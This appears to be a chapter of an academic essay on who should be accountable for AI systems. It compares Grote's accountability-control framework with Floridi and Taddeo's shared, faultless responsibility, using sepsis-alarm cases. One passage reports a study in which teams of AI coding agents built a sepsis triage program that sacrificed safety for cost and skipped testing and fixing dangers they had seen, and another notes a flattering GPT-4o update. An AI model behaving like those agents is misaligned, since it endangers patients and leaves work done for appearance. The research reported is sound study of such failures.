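Sometimes no remedy gives the operator enough control. Grote, Weyer and Stanton (2014) considered what to do in such cases in *Beyond human-centred automation*, an editorial in *Ergonomics*. Parker and Grote cite it for the view that very complex systems might be better fully automated, because it may make no sense to hold people accountable for systems they can no longer understand and control.

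To support shifting accountability to designers and operating companies, Parker and Grote cite an experiment by the engineers Itoh and Inagaki. The experiment tested three ways to help drivers who start to change lanes when another vehicle is in their blind spot. These were a warning sound, a steering wheel that stiffened but still let the driver turn it, and a system that cancelled the driver's steering and kept the car in its lane. Cancelling the driver's steering prevented collisions best, while the warning and the stiff wheel were about equally effective. Drivers accepted having their steering cancelled as readily as they accepted the stiff wheel.

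Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls a system *soft protection* if the driver can override it and *hard protection* if she cannot. Both conflict to some degree with the Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty that required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Japanese regulators also feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could rescue them. Inagaki thought this less likely with emergency systems than with cruise control, because relying on cruise control lets a driver rest, while relying on emergency braking risks her life and gains her nothing useful in the few seconds it operates.

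The experiment shows that a driver can be safer with less influence. But it measured collisions, so it doesn't show who should be accountable for them. A blind spot also favours the machine, because its sensors detect what the driver has missed. Inagaki accepts that such a system can misread a situation. On flight 72, the computers used false data and acted as hard protection for about two seconds.

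Grote's rule would make the manufacturer accountable for what the car does while it ignores the driver's input, and the driver accountable for the rest of the journey. This division works for a device that acts for a few seconds, but it is much harder to apply when a person and a machine-learning system share decisions all day.

### Three levels of autonomous adaptivity

Grote and colleagues base their division on autonomous adaptivity, which is how far an AI system acts and changes without human direction. They also distinguish the system's functioning from the outcomes of its use. For a diagnostic tool, functioning is whether it marks tumours as accurately as its makers promised, and the outcome is whether the patient gets the right diagnosis. In their scheme, "developers" are the engineers and their teams, and "senior managers" are the people above them. The table simplifies their scheme.

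| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | Hand-written rules, or a trained model with few adjustable numbers | A large trained model that no longer learns | A deep neural network that keeps learning in use |
| Control over outcomes | Users, if they can understand the system and make the final decision | Developers in part, by limiting how the system is used; users in part at best | Developers in part, through testing, monitoring and an operating envelope; users have none |
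| Accountability for outcomes | Users | Developers | Developers, or their senior managers if developers have too little control |
| Control over functioning | Developers | Developers | Developers in part |
| Accountability for functioning | Developers | Developers | Developers, or their senior managers if developers have too little control |
| Senior managers' own duties | Giving users and developers enough authority | Stopping users from misusing the control they have left; giving developers enough authority | Setting up monitoring and feedback so that both organisations keep learning |

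Assigning accountability to users or developers is always conditional. Users of a simple system are accountable for outcomes only if they have the information, time and permission to overrule it, and their managers don't punish them for doing so. A hospital that buys a readable model but allows its staff only 30 seconds per patient has not met these conditions, and its managers should have to explain why.

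An organisation can also start with the accountability it wants and choose a system to match. Medical regulators may insist that the doctor remain in control and answer for the diagnosis. Under Grote and colleagues' scheme, the hospital should then buy a tool that doctors can understand. That would exclude many current tools, including those in the radiology studies, unless the hospital could make up for their opacity, as the lung specialists did.

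Grote and colleagues describe a competition in which Amazon asked teams to build programs that could hold engaging conversations through its Alexa assistant. The teams relied mostly on scripted rules instead of more complex large language models, which helped keep the conversations socially acceptable. Grote and colleagues take this as a sign that people who feel accountable for outcomes will keep control over them. The teams may also have found that scripts worked better at the time.

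The scheme is less consistent than it looks in the table. With a frozen model, both users and developers may have partial control over outcomes, yet only developers answer for them. This looks more like a rule that whoever has the most control should answer. One could defend it by saying that developers decide how much control users get, but then a user who ignores a clear warning isn't held accountable enough.

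A system's complexity is also a poor guide to who controls it. Epic's sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula, which would put it near the low end of the scale, but hospital staff had little control over its results because the company kept the formula secret and the patients changed. A large language model may be frozen between releases, which would make it a medium case, and still act in ways that surprise its developers when it works as an agent. A single scale cannot show both how much a system acts without direction and how much it changes without direction, because a system can do a lot of one and little of the other.

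### Operating envelopes

Even if developers cannot explain a model, they can limit what goes into it, what comes out and where people use it. These limits form an operating envelope, an idea Grote and colleagues take from Aleksandre Asatiani and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021 as a way to use AI systems that nobody can fully understand. If developers trained a face-recognition system only on well-lit photographs, for example, they can make it reject dark ones. They can also stop a self-driving car from exceeding the speed limit, whatever its neural network outputs.

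An envelope restores some predictability, because people write the limits by hand and can check them. It also gives a forum something to examine. An investigator can ask why the developers accepted photographs darker than any in the training data, even though nobody can say exactly how a neural network should respond to every photograph.

The sepsis alarms show how a limit might work in practice. When Covid-19 reached the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level. A limit that suspended the model whenever alerts per patient doubled would have caught the change, even if nobody understood the model. The hospitals would still have had to decide what nurses should do without the alarm.

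The main weakness of envelopes is that developers can set limits only on what they can measure. A camera can measure brightness, but no simple test identifies every unusual pedestrian, and a wrong diagnosis can look normal. If a language model drafts discharge letters, a hand-written rule could check that each letter has a section on allergies, but not that the section is correct.

Freezing a model is another kind of limit. Grote (2023) notes that users and regulators can get sound information about a model only if it stays the same for a while. But in acute care, a model that kept learning might make better decisions and save lives, so a regulator who insists on freezing it gains some control but may give up some accuracy.

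### Six propositions about reaching agreement

Someone has to decide who will control and answer for what. Grote and colleagues think the organisations that develop and use a system should do this together, and should revise their decisions as the system changes. They set out six propositions, which amount to the following:

1. The better accountability matches control among developers and users, the more they reduce the risks of AI.
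2. A good match is more likely if they consider the system's autonomous adaptivity early, together with the effect it will have on their control.
3. It is more likely if they share governance instead of leaving decisions to one company.
4. It is more likely if they negotiate for joint gains.
5. They are more likely to negotiate in this way if they share a lot of information and try to see the matter from each other's point of view.
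6. They are also more likely to do so, even if some are far more powerful than others, if they all accept accountability for reducing AI risks as a norm.

Under shared, or "decentralised", governance, the parties agree on rules and enforce them together. Under centralised governance, one company's senior managers set the rules and deal with each of the other parties separately. Uber runs its platform roughly this way, whereas users and outside developers help govern the internet. Grote and colleagues expect shared governance to suit AI because the work is complex and changes quickly, and no single party has all the relevant knowledge.

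Researchers distinguish *integrative* negotiation, in which the parties look for joint gains, from *distributive* negotiation, in which each side treats the other's gain as its own loss. If a vendor and a hospital bargain distributively over a diagnostic tool, each will try to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. The vendor will keep the tool's workings secret, and the hospital will refuse all liability. In an integrative negotiation, the vendor might notice that doctors who understand the tool will make fewer errors. It would then have a reason to reveal more, because fewer errors mean fewer claims against it.

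Grote and colleagues give the example of a company that wanted an AI tool for hiring. Its data scientists needed records of existing employees' performance, but managers and employees were uneasy about handing over their assessments. The human resources team mediated. It argued to managers that the tool would improve hiring, explained the legal and ethical limits on the data to the data scientists, and introduced a new company-wide standard for performance reviews. The parties had to settle who controlled the data before anyone could reasonably be held accountable for the tool's recommendations.

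In another example, researchers developed a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool with a public health agency. After long discussions, they chose a model that everyone could understand over one that was slightly more accurate but far more complex. This fits the theory well, but the parties already had much the same aim, and agreement is harder for a vendor and a customer who disagree about who should pay for errors.

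Grote and colleagues offer the propositions for others to test. Researchers could test the first by comparing hospitals that use the same tool but divide accountability differently. The negotiation claims would be harder to test, because organisations that share information freely may also be better run in other ways, which could explain their lower accident rates.

### When developers lack control

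At the high end of the scale, accountability can pass to people who understand the system less than its developers do. Senior managers usually cannot predict what a network will do with a given input. They meet only one of the three conditions of control, influence, because they can delay a release, pay for more tests or cancel the project. The rule therefore applies to them only if deciding to build or deploy a system counts as control over what it later does.

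It is reasonable to count that decision as control, but doing so limits what managers can fairly answer for. A manager who approves a release controls the approval, so a forum can ask her what she knew, which tests she ordered and why she did not wait. She has no such control over a particular wrong diagnosis two years later. OpenAI's managers, for example, could fairly answer for releasing the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, but not for each flattering reply.

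Grote and colleagues want managers held accountable because they expect that having to answer for an uncontrollable system will motivate managers to set up better procedures and closer ties with independent oversight bodies. They are thinking of companies that push their engineers to the limits of what is possible without adequate safeguards. They mention a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, days after it launched GPT-4o, and accused the company of putting "shiny products" above safety.

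This reverses the rule's usual order, because managers would become accountable first and then gain control by improving the organisation. Grote had argued much the same about designers in 2009. The reversed order makes good sense for people with the money and authority to gain control, but very little for a nurse, who lacks them.

Some systems cannot be controlled well enough by anyone in the company, however good its procedures are. Bainbridge advised against building such systems where failure would be unacceptable. Grote and colleagues do not go that far. They propose surrounding a technical system that may be out of control with a more sophisticated organisation, including safe environments for testing the system and people who attack it to find its faults. They do not say when managers should conclude that this is not enough.

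### Powerful companies and absent parties

The theory depends on companies giving up some of their power. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that stronger parties often benefit at the expense of weaker ones, and their examples are discouraging. US road safety regulators struggled to find out exactly how Tesla's Autopilot worked, and Uber has refused to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and evaluate drivers' performance.

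Grote and colleagues hope that once accountability becomes a shared norm, companies will see that it protects their reputation and accept it. But a company that profits from secrecy and passes the blame to its users has little reason to adopt the norm. A hospital may be able to bargain with a small software firm, but it can hardly negotiate with the company that trained the underlying language model, which may offer the same terms to millions of other users.

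Regulators could force such a company to negotiate. In a 2023 article, Grote wrote that regulation is generally considered the most powerful way to influence how AI develops. The 2026 theory focuses on the parties' own arrangements because Grote and colleagues consider laws slow and hard to enforce where development and use are so entangled. They accept that it is an open question whether self-regulation can succeed.

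People who are subject to a system's decisions, such as job applicants and bank customers, have no direct part in the negotiation. Grote and colleagues consider their interests only indirectly, by assuming that a good match between accountability and control will lead to desired outcomes. They also set aside what the system is for. An employer and a vendor might agree on who controls and answers for a hiring tool that rejects older applicants. The tool would work as both wanted, and a rejected applicant would have no one to question.

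Shared governance is also hard to reconcile with the rule that accountability should follow control. Grote and colleagues want the parties to be jointly in control of, and accountable for, all decisions during a system's life. A radiologist on a joint committee would then share accountability for how the vendor trained its model, although she has one voice among many and may not understand the technical options. Unless one voice counts as enough control, she would have to answer for something she does not control. Joint accountability can also encourage each member to leave a problem to the others. Grote and colleagues want people to share responsibility without diluting it, but a forum that holds the whole committee to account would still need a way to tell which members had done their part.

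## Taddeo and Floridi: responsibility shared by all who contribute

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued for shared responsibility in *How AI can be a force for good* (2018), a two-page article in *Science*. By default, they would hold the radiologist on the joint committee responsible for the results of the vendor's model, along with everyone else who contributed to those results. The article states this view in a few sentences, and most of the reasoning is in a paper Floridi published two years earlier.

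### Delegation and distributed agency

Taddeo and Floridi begin with delegation, which means entrusting a task to an AI system. They see large benefits in it, and cite a finding that AI could reduce diagnostic errors in breast cancer by 85 per cent. The researchers got that figure by combining a program's predictions with a pathologist's diagnoses, so neither the program nor the pathologist achieved it alone. A bad result can be just as hard to trace to one source. Taddeo and Floridi say the effects of AI often come from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware, which they call distributed agency. The idea comes from Floridi's *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), which compares it to distributed knowledge, where the members of a group together know something that none of them knows alone.

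If control is spread this widely, a rule that holds whoever has control accountable may leave no one accountable. Taddeo and Floridi want people to oversee AI systems and correct unfair results, but they consider oversight insufficient if it deals with problems only after they occur. They also want techniques that explain and predict what a system does, and an analysis of the ethical risks from the start of a project. This amounts to asking for more transparency and predictability, two of the three conditions of control.

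Taddeo and Floridi argue that traditional ethics, which rewards or punishes individuals for what they did and intended, was not designed for distributed agency. They favour a model in which an agent's responsibility does not depend on the agent's intentions or ability to control the outcome. Under this model, designers, regulators and users are all responsible, which Taddeo and Floridi expect will nudge them all to behave more responsibly.

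Taddeo and Floridi's model makes people responsible even without control, which is compatible with the aim of "keeping humans in control" in the article's subheading. The model concerns who is responsible until that aim is met. If designers, regulators and users all expect to be responsible for a system, they have a reason to make it easier to control. Grote and colleagues apply the same reasoning to senior managers, but not to users.

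Taddeo and Floridi are also concerned with people's control over their own lives, which is broader than an operator's control over a machine. They worry that systems that profile people and quietly steer their choices will weaken it. A society could keep this broader control by deciding where to allow AI, even if a nurse could not predict what her sepsis alarm would do next. But she would still be responsible for the alarm's results while she waited for someone to improve it.

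### How harmless actions add up to harm

The article draws on a theory from *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) about good or bad outcomes of actions that are individually morally neutral. The overgrazing of a shared pasture is a familiar example, since no single cow does noticeable damage. For an AI example, suppose a company updates its language model to write more concisely, a software firm tells the model to give only the main points, and a hospital limits discharge letters to one page. Each decision is sensible, but together they cause the letters to leave out patients' allergies.

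Floridi thinks traditional ethics overlooks such cases for the following reasons:

1. Traditional ethics focuses on rewarding and punishing individuals, which makes sense only if they acted intentionally.
2. Intention does not carry over to combined effects. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause *C*.
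3. So nobody can fairly reward or punish either of them for *C*.
4. Traditional ethics therefore finds no one responsible for *C*, however harmful it is.

He accepts the second step but would change the focus described in the first. Ethics can also focus on whoever or whatever an action affects, and on whether the action leaves them better or worse off. He compares this to judging a meal by the food instead of by the cook or the cooking. If the food is bad, the next task is to find out who contributed to it and get them to do better.

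The argument rests on too narrow a view of traditional ethics, because people also blame each other for carelessness. If the hospital never checked whether its shorter letters still listed allergies, people can criticise it without a new theory. Faultless responsibility matters mainly when every contributor took reasonable care, or when nobody can find out who did not.

### Three borrowed ideas

Floridi's procedure has five steps. Someone identifies the outcome, then the network of agents that caused it. Each agent in the network is then equally and fully responsible by default, but can override this by showing that it was not involved. The agents correct the outcome, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable.

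The idea of sending responsibility back to the contributors comes from *back propagation*, the usual way to train a neural network. The training procedure compares the network's output with the desired one, works backwards to find how much each weight affected the error, and changes each weight accordingly. Take a tiny network with two weights and the output

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the output is too high by an amount *e*, the procedure lowers the first weight in proportion to *e*x₁ and the second in proportion to *e*x₂. With inputs of 1 and 3, the second weight changes three times as much as the first. A weight whose input is 0 does not change.

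In a society, laws, codes of conduct and incentives serve as these corrections. But training a neural network changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, whereas Floridi's default holds minor and major contributors equally responsible. The comparison therefore supports proportional shares of responsibility better than it supports his default.

Floridi draws on the legal idea of *strict liability*, under which the keeper of an animal or the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of fault. He adapts it in part by leaving responsibility with each agent in the network, whereas the law sometimes transfers it to the company as a whole.

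The third idea, *common knowledge*, comes from logic. A group has common knowledge of a rule when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can produce it. If all the contributors to an AI system know that they will all be responsible for the harm it does, they have a reason to restrain themselves and one another beforehand, which might make the correction unnecessary.

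The procedure does not determine which outcomes are good. Floridi admits that it could equally well turn a good outcome into a bad one, so a society has to choose its values separately. For example, a company that judged its AI system only by sales could use the same method to make everyone involved push for more sales.

Floridi also includes some artificial agents in the network, if they have some control over their actions, interact with others and can learn. He mentions the bots that made about 15 per cent of edits to Wikipedia in 2014, but leaves discussion of their mistakes for another article. An AI system can change in response to correction, but it cannot answer to a forum. In 2018, Taddeo and Floridi named only designers, regulators and users as sharing moral responsibility.

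### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two Dutch court cases. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side. Suppose Alice and Bob are doing so when Carla joins them. Any two of them would be safe, but three abreast are a hazard. The network consists of all three, so each is fully responsible, and any of them can correct the outcome by dropping back. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled this way in 1948, reasoning that each cyclist could very easily put the situation right. Since cyclists are supposed to know the rule, Alice and Bob have a reason to make way as soon as Carla arrives.

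The other case, from 1931, concerned a river where up to three boats were allowed to moor side by side. When a fourth tied up next to them, the court held only the fourth responsible. It took all four boats to break the rule, just as it took all three cyclists to break theirs, but correcting the violation would have been much harder for the first three boats than for the fourth.

The courts treated the cases differently because the cyclists had control that the first three boats lacked. Alice and Bob could see Carla coming, knew what would happen if they stayed where they were, and could slow down. The cyclists' case therefore shows that people can be responsible for a combined result that none of them intended but that they could control. The boats' case suggests that people can't be responsible for a combined result they could not control.

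Floridi suggests that responsibility could depend on how able each agent was to avoid the outcome. His example is two cyclists who are chained together and riding to a locksmith when a third joins them. This would reduce responsibility for many more agents than an exception only for those who were not involved. The pilots of Flight 447, for example, were obviously involved, so by default they would be as responsible as Airbus. If their ability to avoid the crash counts, their share falls sharply, because their training and displays had left them with little control.

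With the more generous exception, Floridi's theory is close to Grote's rule, but it reverses the burden of proof: contributors are responsible until they show that they lacked control. This would be useful against a company that keeps its tests secret, because the company would have to disclose them to escape responsibility. It would be hard on a nurse, who has no access to the evidence that would clear her.

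### Fairness to people who could not have acted otherwise

It seems unfair to hold someone fully responsible for a result she neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi calls this objection reasonable and gives two replies. He says that some cases are simply tragic and the unfairness is real, and refers to the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argued that people are responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when they have bad luck. In other cases, Floridi thinks common knowledge partly makes up for the missing intention, because people know in advance what they will be responsible for. He adds that the aim is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish.

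A warning is useful to a developer, who can act on it, but a nurse who has to respond to every alert can do little with it except resign. Floridi sees part of this problem. He notes that a successful executive can challenge a boss or quit more easily than a young employee can, and concludes that someone still has to judge the circumstances of each case. His assurance about blame is also weaker than it sounds, since elsewhere in the paper he calls the responsible agents blameable or praisable.

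Another objection is that nobody would run such a system in practice. Floridi replies that people already hold chief executives, generals and prime ministers responsible for mistakes they knew nothing about, partly because there is no better method. He presents his own method as a more precise version of that practice. His method covers more people, but it isn't obviously more precise if it holds all of them fully responsible.

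Floridi is more concerned that people will become too cautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, while reckless ones might rely on the others to get out of their way. In the extreme case, nobody would use the shared pasture, for fear of being responsible for its ruin. He would respond with incentives, social pressure on the reckless, and by continuing to hold individuals responsible for taking excessive risks. He also compares the problem to one that businesses solve with insurance. For AI, the burden would probably fall hardest on small firms. A large company might accept full responsibility for a system and carry on, while a small one that built on somebody else's model might give up.

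### When everyone is responsible

Floridi shares Grote's worry about dilution, and writes that too often "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He responds with a model that by default holds each contributor fully responsible instead of dividing responsibility among them, so adding an eleventh contributor does not reduce the responsibility of the other ten. He also expects that the more people are responsible, the more likely one of them is to call for caution.

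That is a prediction about behaviour, and an experiment suggests that it may be wrong. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. But nobody had told these students that each of them would have to answer for doing nothing, and Floridi relies on people being told this.

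Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried something closer to it, but with AI agents instead of people. They asked versions of Anthropic's Claude to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Sometimes a single agent did the whole job, and sometimes one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight others, all running on the same model. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

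Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams accepted less safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 1 and 5 points with the last two.

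Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or to fix a danger they had noticed. The single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average across the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. In a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly.

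One of the remedies they tried resembled Floridi's default. They told all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any safety problem it observed, including problems in other agents' parts. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task. They also tried making one of the eight the safety lead, whose job was to ensure that the whole system was safe and who was allowed to change any file. This worked well with three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements.

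These results favour giving one agent both the duty and the means, but they are weak evidence about people. The AI agents received an instruction but faced no prospect of a tribunal. They also did not go through repeated rounds of praise and blame, as members of Floridi's network would. The coding agents could not message one another in that arrangement, so they could not apply the social pressure he counts on. Still, the result suggests that telling everyone they are responsible may achieve little unless somebody has the job of checking.

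In human organisations, too, it can be unclear who has that job. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), Kropp and Renner, a sociologist and a child psychiatrist, describe a boy they call Noah, who washes his hands compulsively. He is offered a wristband that measures his heart rate and the electrical conductance of his skin, and alerts him when his stress is rising. His therapists depend on sensor data that they cannot fully check, and the engineers depend on clinical knowledge. His parents might respond to the alerts by keeping him away from stressful situations, which would make his anxiety worse.

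Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from the relations among all these participants, and that nobody can assign it to separate actors. Floridi assigns it to every actor separately, which is a better defence against diluting it. Kropp and Renner acknowledge that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else will take responsibility. They respond with guidelines, such as continually checking the data processing and making sure therapists can still judge a patient's progress without the sensors. These are sensible, but each needs a named person to carry it out. Kropp and Renner do identify one decision that belongs to particular people, the decision to introduce the AI system.

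### Where the network ends

Someone has to decide who belongs to a network before sending responsibility back through it. Floridi considers this step uncontroversial in principle, though difficult in practice and sometimes impossible. Yet he says that a network may be as small as three cyclists or as large as a whole society, and that with the right chain of causes, scratching one's foot could lead to terrible harm. The people who caused the discharge letters to omit allergies might include everyone whose web pages the language model learned to be brief from. Noah's reactions could help to train his wristband, so he would belong to its network too.

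Floridi leaves a full account of causation to later work, but he leans towards the view that what counts as a cause depends on the purpose of the inquiry. That gives a reasonable answer for the discharge letters, because the purpose is to improve the next letters and holding millions of web authors responsible would not do so. But this standard limits the network to people who could do something differently, and being able to do so is a form of control. It is therefore hard to see how Floridi can keep the network small while keeping control out of the theory.

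His default also makes it a serious mistake to include the wrong people. Under Floridi's model, a minor contributor who is wrongly included becomes fully responsible and then has to argue that she isn't. If responsibility were proportional, she would bear only a very small share.

### Later work on weapons, accountability and control

Taddeo returned to the problem in 2022 with the philosopher Alexander Blanchard, in an article about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's intervention. *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to that article, summarises their solution. Armed forces may use such a weapon only if a person has accepted responsibility in advance for those of its actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". They insist that it must be voluntary and rule it out for weapons meant to kill, because the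 person would be gambling with other people's lives.

This changes Floridi's 2016 theory, which made contributors responsible by default, whether or not they agreed. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that this is useful for encouraging caution, but they do not think it can justify blaming or praising an individual for what a weapon does. Requiring consent removes much of the unfairness, but it also makes the arrangement depend on volunteers, and an officer whose career is at stake may not feel free to refuse. Consent also doesn't give the volunteer any more control over the weapon.

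In 2023 Taddeo, Floridi and the legal scholar Claudio Novelli defined accountability as answerability to a recognised authority that can question an agent and limit the agent's power. Their definition is close to Bovens's, and its features include a forum and a set of standards. Faultless responsibility does not require such answerability, so on Floridi's account an engineer may be fully responsible for a harmful model and never have to explain herself to anyone.

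In the most recent of these articles, Tsamados, Floridi, Taddeo and their colleagues discuss human control. They argue that supervision suits large general-purpose models badly, because the models work too fast and behave too unpredictably for a supervisor to catch their errors. The group proposes *human–machine teaming*, in which people and AI systems adjust their roles as they work. Such a team needs a shared understanding of the task, good communication, commitments that make each member's behaviour predictable, and conventions built up over time. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for teaming is thin. A review of 76 studies found that researchers had worked mostly in laboratories, using simulations and computer games.

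They also write that if AI takes over so many tasks that operators' abilities diminish, the responsibility operators bear should reflect this. This is close to Grote's view. None of the three later articles rejects faultless responsibility outright, and Floridi had already suggested in 2016 that this default might be adjusted for an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. But the later articles make that adjustment much more prominent, at least for operators, and Taddeo and Floridi now give ability and consent more weight than the *Science* article suggested.

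Floridi's older theory still has one advantage here: the developer is fully responsible from the start, so excusing the operator leaves no responsibility unassigned. If responsibility is instead a fixed quantity to be divided, reducing the operator's share leaves some of it unassigned until somebody else agrees to take it.

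## Whether people can answer for what they do not control

Grote and colleagues would excuse people who lack control, while Taddeo and Floridi would hold them responsible by default.

### A missed alarm

A hospital buys a sepsis alarm. The vendor trained it on records from a data supplier, and it does not learn from new data. Few of the patients in those records were taking steroids, which can suppress fever. The supplier did not mention this, and the vendor never tested the alarm separately on such patients. The hospital installs it without a trial and, to save time, cuts the nurses' routine checks from every four hours to every eight. One night the alarm stays silent for a man on steroids who has sepsis. The nurse finds him at her next scheduled check, too late to save him.

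| | What they could have done | Grote and colleagues | Taddeo and Floridi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Very little, since she kept to the schedule and had no sign that the alarm was failing | Not accountable for the missed alarm | Responsible by default, as a user |
| Hospital | Tested the alarm on its own patients, or kept the four-hourly checks | Accountable for both decisions | Responsible |
| Vendor | Tested the alarm on patients taking steroids, or warned hospitals that it had not | Accountable for the outcome | Responsible |
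| Data supplier | Described the records more fully | Accountable for the records, but not for the death | Responsible by default, as a contributor |

The two positions agree about the vendor and the hospital. They would also agree about the nurse if she had noticed that the man was confused and breathing fast but waited because the alarm was silent. She could have called a doctor, so she would have to answer for waiting.

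As the case stands, the two sides disagree about her responsibility, but less than the table suggests. Floridi was willing to consider reducing people's responsibility when they could hardly have avoided the outcome. If he reduced hers, the two sides would disagree mainly about who has to prove whether she had control.

The disagreement about the data supplier is harder to resolve. Suppose the supplier sold the records for general research, not knowing that anyone would use them to build an alarm. Grote and colleagues would have no reason to hold it accountable for the death. Floridi's default would still include it, and it could do something useful, such as listing patients' drugs in its next set of records.

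### Which kinds of responsibility need control

Part of the dispute arises because "responsible" has several meanings. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides Matthias's responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. These four kinds of responsibility depend on control to different degrees.

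*Culpability* means deserving blame for doing wrong, given what one intended, knew or controlled. Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, and it does seem to need control. The nurse has a good excuse, because she could not have known that the alarm was missing a case. But earlier control may be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would blame a properly trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, even if he could not have predicted those particular deaths.

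*Moral accountability* is a duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, who may only want to understand them. It is weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense, because the person asking needs no power to judge or impose consequences. Although the nurse controlled almost nothing that night, she can tell the man's family what she did and why. She cannot tell them why the alarm stayed silent. Explaining something therefore requires transparency about it, but not the power to predict or change it. The hospital could fill this gap in her explanation without giving her more influence, by having someone from the vendor explain the alarm's part to the family.

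*Public accountability* is the duty of public bodies and officials to explain their actions to a public forum. In older bureaucracies, the official who met a citizen usually had some discretion over the case. Digital systems shift much of that discretion to the specialists who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data, many of whom work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of US welfare systems whose contractors could not or would not explain their errors. If the hospital is public, its director has to explain the death to a health authority, even if she had no control over the model. She can do this properly only if the vendor has to show her its test results, which she needs to insist on before signing the contract.

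*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and to promote shared goals such as patients' safety. Nobody can have a duty to prevent what they cannot affect, so active responsibility requires some influence over the next case, though not over the last one. The vendor's engineers have this duty as soon as they hear of the death, even if they could not have predicted it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways people fall short of it. The manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that it isn't her job to reduce the harm her products do. Soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully, but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

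Compensation requires the least control of all. An insurer can pay the man's family even though it had nothing to do with his death. But paying them would neither show whether anyone had acted wrongly nor improve the alarm.

If being "accountable" includes having to explain one's conduct, Grote and colleagues' rule excuses too much, because the nurse should still tell an inquiry what she saw and did. If being "responsible" includes deserving blame, Floridi's default is too harsh on her. It seems best to ask everyone involved for an explanation, and to base punishment and blame on what each of them could have done.

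### The view that there is no responsibility gap

Matthias thought that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could justly be blamed. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, reply that this leaves no gap in responsibility. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. On this view, the vendor is to blame for the man's death if it should have tested its alarm on patients taking steroids. If everyone took reasonable care, his death is a misfortune, and it is not odd that nobody is to blame.

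Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem lies in the machine. A machine has causal control over some events, such as whether a nurse comes to a bedside, and they think it should imitate *guidance control*, which is roughly the control people have when their own decision-making responds to reasons. A good doctor knows that a normal temperature means little in a patient on steroids. An alarm that treats it as a good sign fails to respond to a reason that matters. If a machine falls short in this way and is riskier than is morally acceptable, it has what they call a "control gap". This gap is a defect in the machine, whereas the accountability-control gap is a mismatch between what a person is accountable for and what they control.

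Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this difficulty against a related view that the philosophers Simpson and Müller defended in 2016. Simpson and Müller pointed out that people accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. They argued that people would accept AI failures on similar terms, as long as the makers had reduced the risk as far as was technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI. If engineers set it alone, they may honestly conclude after every accident that they did all anyone could expect. Courts in medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely only on doctors' opinions of what was reasonable, partly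 because those opinions can favour the profession.

Suppose the alarm catches 900 of every 1,000 patients with sepsis, and the vendor and the regulator both consider this acceptable. Fifty of the 1,000 take steroids. The alarm misses 35 of these and 65 of the other 950, so a patient on steroids has a 70 per cent chance of being missed, compared with about 7 per cent for everyone else. This might well violate Simpson and Müller's requirement to minimise the risk to each person, but nobody would find out unless someone thought to count the steroid patients separately.

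Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue convincingly that a harm does not mean someone must be to blame. But the other gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe can remain even if there is no gap in blame. A vendor and its engineers may be blameless, yet the vendor may be unable to explain why its alarm did not sound, and the engineers may not realize that it is now their job to look for other groups of patients whom the alarm tends to miss.

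### Pressing the start button

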